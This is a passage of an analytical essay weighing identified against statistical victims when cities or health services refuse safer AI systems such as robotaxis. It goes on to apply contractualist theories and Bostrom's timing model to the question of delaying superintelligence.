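People who die because of a refusal are much harder to identify. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and the city bans robotaxis that would have done 5% of the driving with 80% fewer deaths. Without the ban, about four fewer people would have died (100 × 5% × 80%). The police know the names of all 100 victims and have a file on each crash, but the files don't show whether a robotaxi would have replaced one of the drivers if there had been no ban.

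If the rest of the traffic would have been the same without the ban, each victim had on average a 4% chance of being one of the four. A father who says that the ban killed his daughter is therefore probably wrong. About four families could say this truthfully, but they don't know that it is true of them.

There may be no fact about which four people robotaxis would have saved. Robotaxis would also have changed the timing of other people's trips, so some of the other 96 victims would have missed their crashes and different people would have died instead. The city would still have had about four fewer deaths, but nobody could write a correct list of the four people saved. By contrast, if a vaccine fails in children with a rare gene, particular children have that gene even if no doctor can test for it.

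The problem becomes much smaller if AI takes over nearly all the driving. In the imaginary city where AI would cut deaths from 100 to 20, practically all of the 100 people killed by human drivers would have survived if AI had been driving, so a campaigner could put any of their faces on a poster. But no city faces that choice yet, because no company has enough driverless cars to replace all of a city's drivers.

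Trapped miners and patients awaiting an operation are identified victims, because their rescuers know whom they are trying to save. Refusing medical AI can also leave an identified victim afterwards, if the tool a hospital declined later finds a missed tumour on a dead patient's old mammogram. Her family couldn't be sure that earlier treatment would have saved her, but they would have a much better case for blaming the refusal than the family of someone killed on the road.

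Campaigners can sometimes find an identified victim of a road policy too. Jenni and Loewenstein describe how supporters of "three strikes" sentencing in the United States named victims of violent crimes that the policy would have prevented. A supporter of robotaxis could look for someone killed by a drunk driver who had first tried to book one. That would be fair evidence about one death, but it wouldn't show how many such deaths there were.

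### Whether named victims change opinion

Americans became more afraid of self-driving cars around the time Herzberg died. AAA, the American motoring association, found in April 2018 that 73% of drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% in late 2017. But five days after her death, a Tesla using Autopilot crashed in California and killed its driver, Walter Huang. The survey can't separate the effects of the two crashes, or show whether people were reacting to Herzberg herself or to the news that the car that hit her had failed to stop.

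Another example is KitKat, a cat who lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District and was killed by a Waymo in October 2025. Neighbours built a shrine, and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called for letting local voters decide whether driverless cars could operate there. Human drivers often kill cats without any such response. But KitKat was already well known locally, and many San Franciscans already disliked the cars, so it is hard to know how much his death changed.

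Researchers could test the effect of identification directly by giving people the same report of a driverless-car crash, with or without the victim's name and photograph, and asking whether the cars should stay on the road. Psychologists don't seem to have published such an experiment. The studies of blame described earlier varied whether a person or a machine was driving, not how much people knew about the victim.

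The charity experiments are imperfect evidence here, because they are about helping someone in need, while a crash has already harmed its victim. More relevantly, Ilana Ritov and Eyal Zamir found in 2014 that people were less willing to accept policies such as affirmative action if the people who would lose out were identified. By analogy, people might object more to driverless cars if they knew whom the cars would hurt, but nobody knows that when a city decides whether to allow them. Studies of support for policies have also generally found that an appeal about one victim is less effective than statistics, the opposite of the usual pattern for donations. The claim that named victims turn the public or regulators against safer AI systems is therefore mostly an inference.

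### What a single crash reveals

People may also respond strongly to a driverless car's victim because her death is evidence of how safe the car is. Uber's test cars had driven only about three million miles when one killed Herzberg. At the American average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about a 3% chance of a death over that distance, while a system ten times as dangerous would have had about a 28% chance.

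Suppose a regulator had thought it equally likely that Uber's system was as safe as human drivers or ten times as dangerous. After one death, she should have been about 90% sure that it was ten times as dangerous (0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.03)). She would not have needed to know anything about the person who died.

Investigators then found a fault that could easily have killed someone else. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software was not designed to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been watching a video on her phone. Every car running Uber's software had the same fault, whereas we learn little about other human drivers when one fails to see a pedestrian.

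Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash but let Waymo continue, which makes sense if he was responding to a problem with Uber. AAA had asked about self-driving cars in general, so people who became afraid of all of them were drawing a broader conclusion than one company's fault could justify.

Other cases suggest that regulators respond more to faults than to identified victims. News reports around the world named Joshua Brown after he died in his Tesla in 2016, but federal investigators closed their inquiry without finding a safety defect or ordering a recall. Waymo kept its robotaxis on the road after the deaths in San Francisco and Arizona in 2025, in which other drivers hit its cars. In 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a woman whose name the public never learned, although the state also accused the company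 of withholding information. In October 2025 federal regulators opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus, even though the car injured nobody.

These are only a few cases, and the fault may have been found partly because there was a victim. Investigators examined Uber's software so closely because Herzberg had died. When a human driver kills a pedestrian, the police may find out whether he was drunk or speeding, but they don't normally ask whether a robotaxi would have stopped in time.

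## Whether statistical lives count for less

Nobody can name the people who will die because a city keeps its human drivers. Someone who refuses a safer system could accept that more people will die without it and still argue that these deaths count for less than the death of an identifiable person. Critics of the refusal have to assume that the unidentified deaths count in full.

### Equal worth

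Writing about AIDS in Africa, the philosophers Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler rejected any discount for statistical lives. They wanted health services to spend a limited budget on preventing infections if this would save more people than treating those who were already ill. They wrote that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved" (quoted in Żuradzki 2018, *The normative significance of identifiability*). If a woman catches the virus in three years and dies of it, her death won't be any less bad because nobody could identify her today.

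Brock also held that, if all lives have equal worth, anyone who gives priority to identified victims must justify it without treating their lives as worth more. Stefánsson accepts this condition in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. Having seen a victim's photograph doesn't meet it. It might be enough that she will certainly die without help while each of the others probably won't, because that reason is about her danger and would apply to anyone in her position.

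Norman Daniels has defended a reason of this kind. He writes in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* that he once thought the preference for identified victims had no moral force, but that arguments on both sides convinced him that reasonable people can disagree. Suppose Alice will die without help, and so will one of four other women, though nobody knows which. You can save Alice or save whichever of the others would have died. One woman dies either way, but without your help Alice has no chance of surviving, while each of the others has a 75% chance. Daniels thinks this concentration of risk favours saving Alice. Stefánsson points out that Daniels uses the concentration of risk only to break ties, so it wouldn't justify letting two statistical people die to save her.

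Żuradzki changes the case so that all five people will die unless you act. You can save Anthony for certain, or save one of the four others at random. If we should spread chances fairly, it now seems better to give four people a 25% chance each than to give Anthony a 100% chance. Daniels's appeal to fair chances can therefore favour unidentified people.

### Statistical victims on both sides

Suppose a regulator decides that a statistical life counts half as much as an identified one. Every death in the imaginary city is statistical beforehand, so the discount turns 100 deaths a year under human drivers and 20 under AI into 50 and 10. The AI is still five times safer. The discount affects how much the city should give up to save 80 lives a year, but not which choice leads to fewer deaths.

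When the regulator approved the robotaxis, the woman one of them later killed was a statistical life, just like the people they would save. This is easy to miss after the crash, when the public knows her name but not who was saved. Counting her life in full and theirs at half would apply the discount for statistical lives to them but not to her.

A discount on statistical lives matters more when one side's burden falls on a few identifiable people, such as workers in a closed lane or taxi drivers about to lose their jobs. It also matters when the money for an AI system could instead treat a patient who needs care now.

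### One child or a million people

A health service can afford either an operation to save a child who will otherwise die or an AI screening tool that removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million people, but not both. The tool would save ten lives on average (1,000,000 × 1/100,000).

Anyone who adds up lives will choose the tool. Contractualists in the tradition of T. M. Scanlon instead ask whether any person, speaking only for herself, could reasonably reject the principle behind a decision, so they don't add up different people's claims. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache each. However many other people there are, each would suffer only a mild headache, so none of them has a claim as strong as Ann's.

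Johann Frick extended this reasoning to risk in a 2015 article. His view, ex ante contractualism, holds that the strength of a person's claim depends on how much a choice would improve her prospects beforehand. Saving the child would spare her from certain death, while the tool would reduce each of the million people's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so the child's claim is 100,000 times stronger than anyone else's. About ten people will die without the tool, but none of them can say now that she is one of the ten. On this view, the health service should therefore save the child, even if the tool would protect a billion people and save 10,000 of them, because each person's claim would be as small as before.

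Frick argues for judging people's claims beforehand by starting from what you would choose for a single person. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Rüger values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, so the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child on average and the safer one 8. If you were choosing for one child, you would choose the riskier vaccine. Frick thinks you can justify making the same choice for all of them, although about 1,000 will die, because you did what was best for each child on the evidence you had. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues similarly that dealing with a group may just consist of dealing with many individuals,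 so we should do what has the best expected outcome for each person.

Frick's view puts one child ahead of ten statistical lives, but it still counts against banning AI cars in the imaginary city, where everyone would be safer with them.

Frick's view can support refusing a safer system when it raises the risk to a few people. Suppose driverless cars on a freeway raise the yearly risk of death for 50 road workers by 10 in 10,000 each, and lower it for a million motorists by 0.1 in 10,000 each. On average, 0.05 more workers and ten fewer motorists die each year. But each worker has a claim 100 times as strong as any motorist's, so Frick's view supports keeping the cars off the freeway. This could be one way to defend an order like California's. Requiring the cars to stay out of closed lanes would be better still, because motorists would keep their protection.

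### Frick's limits and Rüger's objection

Frick thinks the strongest claim can sometimes be outweighed. He imagines a trapped miner, Jones, whose rescue would use up the money for making the mine safer. The safety improvements would reduce the risk of dying in a future accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Frick would rescue Jones, although the improvements would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the improvements would save twenty. Frick accepts that if they would save enough lives, we should let Jones die, and he suggests that contractualists should then also consider people's well-being in general. He doesn't say how many lives are enough, so his view doesn't settle whether ten lives outweigh the child's.

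His critics think this concession undermines his view. Stefánsson objects that Frick has no principled way to weigh fairness to Jones against the well-being of the other miners. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that the extra principle would have to let many deaths outweigh one death without letting many headaches outweigh it. If we had such a principle, he thinks, we could use it for all these cases and wouldn't need Frick's.

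Rüger mainly objects that Frick's view allows the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box of ordinary glass, killing Zeta inside, or at the 25 boxes of heavy glass, which will stop the bullets but crack and leave the people inside slightly disfigured. Contractualists would save Zeta, because none of the others would lose nearly as much.

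If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Rüger puts life with the disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you should now let him kill the person in the weak box. The result also depends on the number of hostages. On the same calculation, you should save her if there are 20 and let her die if there are 22, though nobody's injury would be any better or worse.

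Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". He can say that each hostage would choose the same gamble for herself, as people do when they accept a small risk of death to drive to a party. By the same reasoning, a city could keep its human drivers, but only if every resident, including those who never drive, cared more about human driving than about the safety she gave up.

Żuradzki also objects that Frick's view makes what we owe people depend on how much it costs to identify them. Suppose a vaccine doesn't work for children with a rare gene. On Frick's view, we should treat these children as identified victims if a simple, free test would show who they are, but we may treat the risk as spread over everyone if the test is extremely expensive. A car company whose software detects some people badly could therefore owe them much less if identifying them was expensive, even though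 they would be in just as much danger.

### Judging by what happens

Ex post contractualists compare the complaints people will have once the harm has happened, and they don't give a person's death less weight because that person was unlikely to be the one who died. In the health service's choice, somebody will almost certainly die either way, so the complaints on both sides are equally strong. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to settle such ties.

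Rüger adds that we should ask how likely it is that enough people will die to break the tie. Among the 100 miners, there is only about a 60% chance that at least two would die without the safety improvements, so it isn't obvious that an ex post contractualist should abandon Jones. Among the million people, the chance that at least two would die without the screening tool is over 99.9%, if their risks are independent. An ex post contractualist should therefore buy the tool.

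But the same view seems to favour the vaccine that paralyses a million children's legs, because with the other one some child is almost certain to die. It also makes ordinary driving hard to justify, since driving will kill somebody. That problem is no argument for keeping human drivers, because in the imaginary city the strongest complaints on each side are equal and fewer people die with the AI.

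Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* combines the two approaches by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. AI drivers would reduce both in that city.

### Whether there is anyone the system would have saved

If a city bans robotaxis and four more people die as a result, there may be no fact about which four would have lived. Caspar Hare thinks this matters more than whether we know their names. Żuradzki sets out two rules from Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012). Under these rules, other things being equal, we should concentrate good effects on one person rather than several, and spread bad effects over several people rather than one.

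Suppose again that you can save either Alice or whichever of her four friends would have died, but that nothing yet settles which friend that is. If you help the friends, you raise each one's chance of living from 75% to 100%, and afterwards none of them can truthfully say that she would otherwise be dead. Hare's rule favours helping Alice, because that does something very good for one person, while helping the friends does something quite good for each of four.

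On this view, a ban on robotaxis does something slightly bad to everyone on the road, and perhaps nothing terrible to anyone in particular. But four more people would still have died. Hare's rules also hold only when other things are equal, and Stefánsson notes that Hare doesn't try to justify saving one identified person instead of a greater number. If the rules did justify that, a polluter could make the deaths it caused less serious by leaving it to chance who died.

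### What a chance of survival is worth

Stefánsson tries to justify giving identified people some priority, but not priority over any number of others. He argues that a gain in a person's chance of survival matters more, morally, when that chance is low, just as a pair of shoes is worth more to somebody who has none than to somebody who has ten pairs. On this view, a gain of one percentage point usually does more good for someone with a 10% chance of living than for someone with an 80% chance, although both lives have equal worth.

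He illustrates this with the square root. If a survival chance of *p* has a moral value of √*p*, rescuing the trapped miner raises the value of his chance from 0 to 1. Raising the chances of 100 other miners from 80% to 81% adds only about 0.56 in total, so we should rescue him, although each choice saves one life on average. But raising the chances of ten million miners from 80% to 90% would add over 500,000, so we should help them instead of him.

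On the same formula, the AI screening tool has a value of about 5 and the child's operation has a value of 1. The people screened are already almost certain to survive, and each person's gain is worth half what it would be if equal increases in the chance of survival always had equal value. Statistical lives therefore count about half as much as the child's on this formula. The health service should buy the tool, but if the tool would save fewer than two lives on average, the service should save the child instead.

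Even that discount may be too large for road deaths. Stefánsson thinks a gain in survival chance may start to matter more again as survival becomes nearly certain. An American has about a 99.99% chance of getting through a year without dying on the road, so Stefánsson's argument gives little reason to discount these deaths.

Stefánsson's view has an odd implication, which he illustrates with an example from Nir Eyal. During an air raid, a street lamp left on beside a house makes the house an easy target. If you turn the lamp off, the bomb will hit a different house at random. Stefánsson accepts that you have some reason to pay to turn it off, because this spreads the risk, even though just as many people will die. A regulator who followed this reasoning could spend money on evening out people's risks when the same money might have saved a life elsewhere.

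### Small risks and smaller harms

Francis assumes that we may add up some harms but not others. On this view, called partial aggregation, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. To apply it to risk, we need to know whether a small chance of death should count more like a death or like a headache.

Francis asks us to choose between saving one Californian, Ted, and saving 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being picked. If we treated those chances like headaches, which can't add up to outweigh a death, we would have to save Ted, which Francis finds impossible to accept. He also thinks it makes no difference whether the deaths would come separately or together. If there were a 1-in-10,000 chance that all eight million would die, he would remove it rather than save 100 Texans from certain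 death. A regulator worried that one software fault could crash a whole fleet at once could use the same reasoning to argue against approving a system that was otherwise only slightly safer.

Francis also rejects the ex post view. In one case, 99 million people each hold one of 100 million lottery tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. The ex post view implies that the broken fingers don't count, because somebody will almost certainly die if the lottery goes ahead. But if only one person held a ticket, everyone would agree that the fingers count. Francis thinks this change is unjustified, because each ticket-holder's risk is the same in both cases.

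His solution is that a small risk of death always counts against a certain death, because a life is at stake in both, but isn't strong enough to stop smaller harms from counting. The health service should therefore buy the screening tool, since its users' claims all count and add up to ten lives.

A drawback of Francis's view is that it implies enough minor benefits can outweigh a statistical death. He defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment. Making the screens pollutes the air, which on a very rough estimate kills between 100 and 330 people a year, but it is far from obvious that airlines should remove them. Irritation with robotaxis that block the street would therefore count against the lives they save. For that irritation to outweigh the lives saved in the imaginary city, though, the average resident would have to mind the AI cars more than she minded an extra 80-in-a-million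 chance of dying each year.

### People who may not exist

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives ex post contractualists a new reason to favour identified people. Suppose you must either point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person in front of you and pull the trigger, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of having somebody inside. The chance of a death is the same, but Zameska thinks you should destroy the box. If you shoot the person and the box turns out to be empty, you can't tell them that you were sparing someone else.

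Under contractualism, we owe a justification only to actual people. Zameska therefore gives a definite standpoint, which we know somebody occupies, priority over an indefinite one, which may be empty.

It isn't clear which kind of claim a road victim has. The people on a city's streets exist, like the person in front of the gun, but "the person who will die because of the ban" may describe nobody, like "the person in the box". On the earlier estimate for Washington, stopping a full fleet of robotaxis would lead to about one extra fatal crash every four years if passengers would otherwise drive. The chance of at least one extra fatal crash would then be about 22% in a given year and about 99% over twenty years. It would be strange if the victims' claims became much stronger just because the council made the ban longer.

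The box example is also less clear than it looks, because Zameska allows that somebody may already have picked the person who might go into the box. That person exists even if she never goes in, and she faced the same one-in-six risk as the person in front of the gun. It is hard to see why her claim should have lower priority.

### Taxi drivers in New York

Senator Sepulveda's bill to require human drivers in New York is partly meant to protect more than 100,000 jobs. He doubts that driverless cars are safer. Americans have about a 1.1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the road each year. If driverless cars cut that risk by 80%, it would fall to about 0.2 in 10,000. In a hypothetical state with ten million residents, 100,000 of whom drive for hire, road deaths would fall from about 1,100 to about 200 a year.

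The figure of 900 lives saved a year assumes AI does nearly all the driving. Sepulveda's bill covers only vehicles for hire. If such vehicles do 5% of the driving, allowing driverless ones would save about 45 lives a year. New York's roads are also safer than the national average, so the true figure would probably be lower still.

We can compare one resident's gain with one driver's loss by measuring both in days. Someone with forty years to live gains a 0.9-in-10,000 chance each year of avoiding a death that would shorten her life by twenty years on average. That comes to 0.072 years (40 × 0.00009 × 20), or about 26 days. If a day out of work is half as good as a day in work, a driver loses more than this after about seven and a half weeks without a job. If only vehicles for hire become driverless, the resident gains little more than a day, and a driver without a job loses more than that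 within three days.

On Frick's view, the drivers therefore have a good case for the ban, at least before he adds other principles. AI driving would make them safer too, but for most of them, gaining 26 days would not make up for a lost career. The comparison could go the other way for people in unusual danger. A cyclist with ten times the average risk would gain almost nine months if AI did all the driving, which may outweigh what many drivers would lose. But a contractualist would have to compare her with the driver who would lose most, perhaps a man of sixty who would never find work again.

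Adding everyone's claims together gives a different answer. There are 100 residents for each driver, so if AI did all the driving, the residents' gains would total 2,600 days of life per driver, enough to outweigh about fourteen years of unemployment. If only vehicles for hire became driverless, the gains would outweigh about nine months of unemployment. These are averages, and some drivers would find other work quickly.

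| View | AI does all the driving | AI drives only vehicles for hire |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all lives, or Francis's view | Allow, unless drivers lose over 14 years of work on average | Allow, unless they lose over nine months |
| Stefánsson's square root | Allow, unless they lose over seven years | Allow, unless they lose over four months |
| Frick's view without other principles | Probably ban | Ban |
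| Ex post contractualism, with or without Zameska's priority | Allow | Allow |

Ex post contractualists would allow the cars in both cases because somebody will almost certainly die on the road either way, fewer people will die with the cars, and losing a job is not as bad as dying. Hare's rules don't settle this, since a job and a life are not equal goods. The drivers' lives must also count in full. If losing their work raised their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, ten more of them would die each year. Those deaths would offset little of the gain where the cars save 900 lives, but more than a fifth of it where they save 45.

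The state could also allow the cars and pay the drivers. Giving each driver $50,000 would cost $5 billion, or $500 per resident. Even if only vehicles for hire became driverless, that would be about $2.8 million for each life saved over forty years, well below the $10 million or more at which American regulators commonly value a statistical life. The state can compensate a driver for at least part of the loss, but it can't compensate a pedestrian who dies because of the ban. If the payment covered the whole loss, the drivers would no longer have the strongest claim, and Frick's view would favour the cars too.

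Compensation for the people the cars kill is harder to explain on Frick's view. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the victims of useful but risky activities are owed a reasonable payment. A driver can object before the cars arrive because he knows he will probably lose his job. A pedestrian whose risk falls has nothing to object to beforehand, and on this view her family has no complaint if she is unlucky and a car kills her. An ex post contractualist can say that the family has a complaint because she died.

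Money might not replace a trade that someone was proud of, and the legislature might promise to pay and then not do so. A driver has no reason to drop his objection just because the state could have compensated him. Anyone who opposes Sepulveda's bill because of the people it would kill should therefore also support paying the drivers. Sepulveda would need to explain why the state should protect the drivers with a ban instead of paying them.

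## Delaying powerful AI and the deaths it might prevent

New York's bill would keep out cars that have already driven hundreds of millions of miles elsewhere. Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI leads to deaths also applies to systems that nobody has built. The most important of these is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Some people hope it would cure diseases and reverse ageing, and others fear it would kill everyone.

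### What a year's delay could cost

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose, as an extreme assumption, that powerful AI would end all deaths as soon as people began to use it. If they delayed it for a year, about 60 million people, or 0.73% of everyone alive, would die when AI could have saved them. If safety research during that year lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.73 percentage points, it would save about the same number of lives on average (0.0073 × 8.2 billion).

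If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, six million people would die because of a year's delay. The delay would break even in expected lives if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.07 percentage points. The comparison also depends on how long the people AI saved would live. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured what was killing them but did not stop them ageing, they might live another ten years on average, whereas the average person alive today has about 40 years left. The table shows how far a year's delay would have to lower the chance of everyone dying to break even.

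| Deaths AI would prevent | Counting lives | Counting years of life |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 percentage points | 0.18 percentage points |
| One in ten | 0.07 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |

If AI also stopped ageing, the people it saved could expect to live as long as everyone else, and the break-even point would go back up to about 0.7 points.

These figures assume that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. If that risk is still 50% after the delay, the break-even point is about half as high, because someone who dies during the wait would have had only about an even chance of surviving an immediate launch.

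A given reduction in risk is also easier to achieve when the risk is large. If AI would prevent all deaths, a year of research has to remove about 3% of a 20% risk to justify the delay, but more than a third of a 2% risk. People who think the risk is small therefore have more reason to oppose waiting.

### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many readers to the dangers of superintelligence, makes a fuller calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against building superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because people are already dying of disease and old age. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

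In his simplest model, we either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so people live about another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If success would raise the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

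A patient can also put off an operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon. In Bostrom's basic timing model, everyone has a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), which falls to 1 in 1,400 if the launch succeeds. Safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and the death rates before and after a successful launch are *m₀* and *m₁*, the best wait in years is:

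*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

If this is negative, it is best to launch immediately. When the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. Launching is then optimal in the model even though there is still about a 19% chance that everyone will die. The next table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

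| Yearly cut in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

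An early launch is better when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The wait is also short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small.

The results depend heavily on how people value the future. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again.

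In Bostrom's later models, researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system to study. They might make very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. He finds that in many cases we should develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

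Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. Companies might move their work to countries that take fewer precautions, or armies might continue it in secret. Faster chips could accumulate during the pause and make progress dangerously sudden afterwards. He thinks a pause by the leading developer is less likely to backfire in these ways than a government ban, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

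### How many people would die while waiting

Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies 205 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the actual number. People do have roughly 40 years left on average, but most of them will die towards the end of that time. In the model, 22% of people now alive would be dead after ten years, compared with about 7 or 8% at today's death rate.

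If the initial risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year, Bostrom's model recommends waiting eight months. With the actual death rate of 0.73%, the same formula gives a wait of nearly 12 years, or about ten if we allow for the death rate rising as people now alive grow older. After ten years, the risk at launch would be about 7%, compared with almost 19% after eight months. The difference is smaller if safety research is very fast. If it halves the risk each year, the wait rises from 2.6 years to about 4.4.

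Correcting the death rate weakens Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually short. It doesn't refute his point that waiting leads to more deaths, and he asks readers not to fixate on his numbers.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's model gives him about a 16% chance of dying in those seven years even without AI. That is far too high for a healthy man of his age, so he has more to lose from an early launch than the model implies.

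### People who are not yet born

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He acknowledges that including future generations could change the answer, and cites his 2003 paper, where he showed that even a very long delay could be best if it made human extinction less likely. Suppose extinction would prevent another 12 billion births over the next century. If those lives count equally, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points, instead of 0.73. Philosophers disagree about whether such lives should count, since someone who is never born can't miss being alive.

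*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, with other threats to humanity's survival, such as war. As Bostrom describes the model, we should delay the launch as long as another year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by more than that year's risk from other threats. If other threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, research that made AI 0.2 percentage points safer would justify waiting another year. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

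In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He thought the paper's comparison with surgery left out the patient's wishes, as if a planner had scheduled the operation for her. Bostrom answered that he was exploring one moral view without endorsing it as the whole truth, and that his analysis could inform the decision no matter who made it. He added that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch.

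Another critic said that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they were benefiting their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Someone else in the discussion cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

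But people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care about them a good deal. If only people now alive matter, it would be an improvement for everyone to live slightly longer and then for humanity to die out painlessly. Few people would accept that, and Bostrom says he doesn't take this view to be correct. Others can easily leave out the assumption when they repeat his conclusion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed a summary of the paper with the claim that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

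### Whether a pause would end

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than making sure we don't stop too much. She thinks regulating AI too heavily would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. She compares worrying about stopping too much to being on fire and refusing to let someone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again.

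If AI killed everyone alive, it would kill as many people as now die in 137 years. But if powerful AI would end all deaths, a year's halt that lowered that risk by only 0.1 percentage points would allow many more deaths than it prevented, at least if we count only people now alive. Grace's comparison is most convincing if a halt would make AI much safer, or if future generations count.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, makes the opposite case. This pseudonymous writer thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause would probably scare off investors. Progress would then depend on the gradual improvement of computer chips, and would be hard to restart.

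How much risk of a pause becoming permanent is acceptable depends on what AI could achieve. Suppose a short pause would cut the risk of everyone dying from 20% to 10%. If people would live another 1,400 years after success, as Bostrom assumes, launching now gives them 1,120 years on average. Pausing gives them an average of 1,260 years if the pause ends and 40 if it doesn't, so it is worth it if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 11%. If AI would only raise average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the pause is worth it if that chance is below about 43%.

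Neither Grace nor wolajacy offers a way to measure that chance. The loss of investment that wolajacy describes might cause a long delay rather than a permanent one, since better chips would make it cheaper to start again. But a thirty-year delay would affect a woman of 80 much as a permanent one would, because she would be unlikely to outlive it.

### A rescue that nobody has tested

A city considering Waymo can look at its record over 271 million miles, but nobody can collect a similar record for superintelligence. By the 3/*N* rule used earlier for fatal crashes, we would need about 300 launches without a catastrophe to show that the chance of a launch killing everyone was below 1%, and a single failure along the way would kill everyone.

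Researchers can test a system before they launch it, but they may not learn enough from the results. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each safety test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If we started out thinking the two equally likely, one pass would make us only 53% sure we had the safer one (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

Someone calculating the best date to launch a powerful AI would have to rely on expert forecasts, which are a poor substitute for a safety record. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people greatly changed their forecasts in November 2026, after the research group METR published a report on the acceleration of AI research. The safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was real but thought people had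 changed their minds too much.

The benefits are also uncertain, because saving 60 million lives a year depends on AI finding cures and on people receiving them. If powerful AI that didn't kill everyone had only a 30% chance of ending deaths, the break-even point for a year's delay would fall from 0.73 percentage points to about 0.22.

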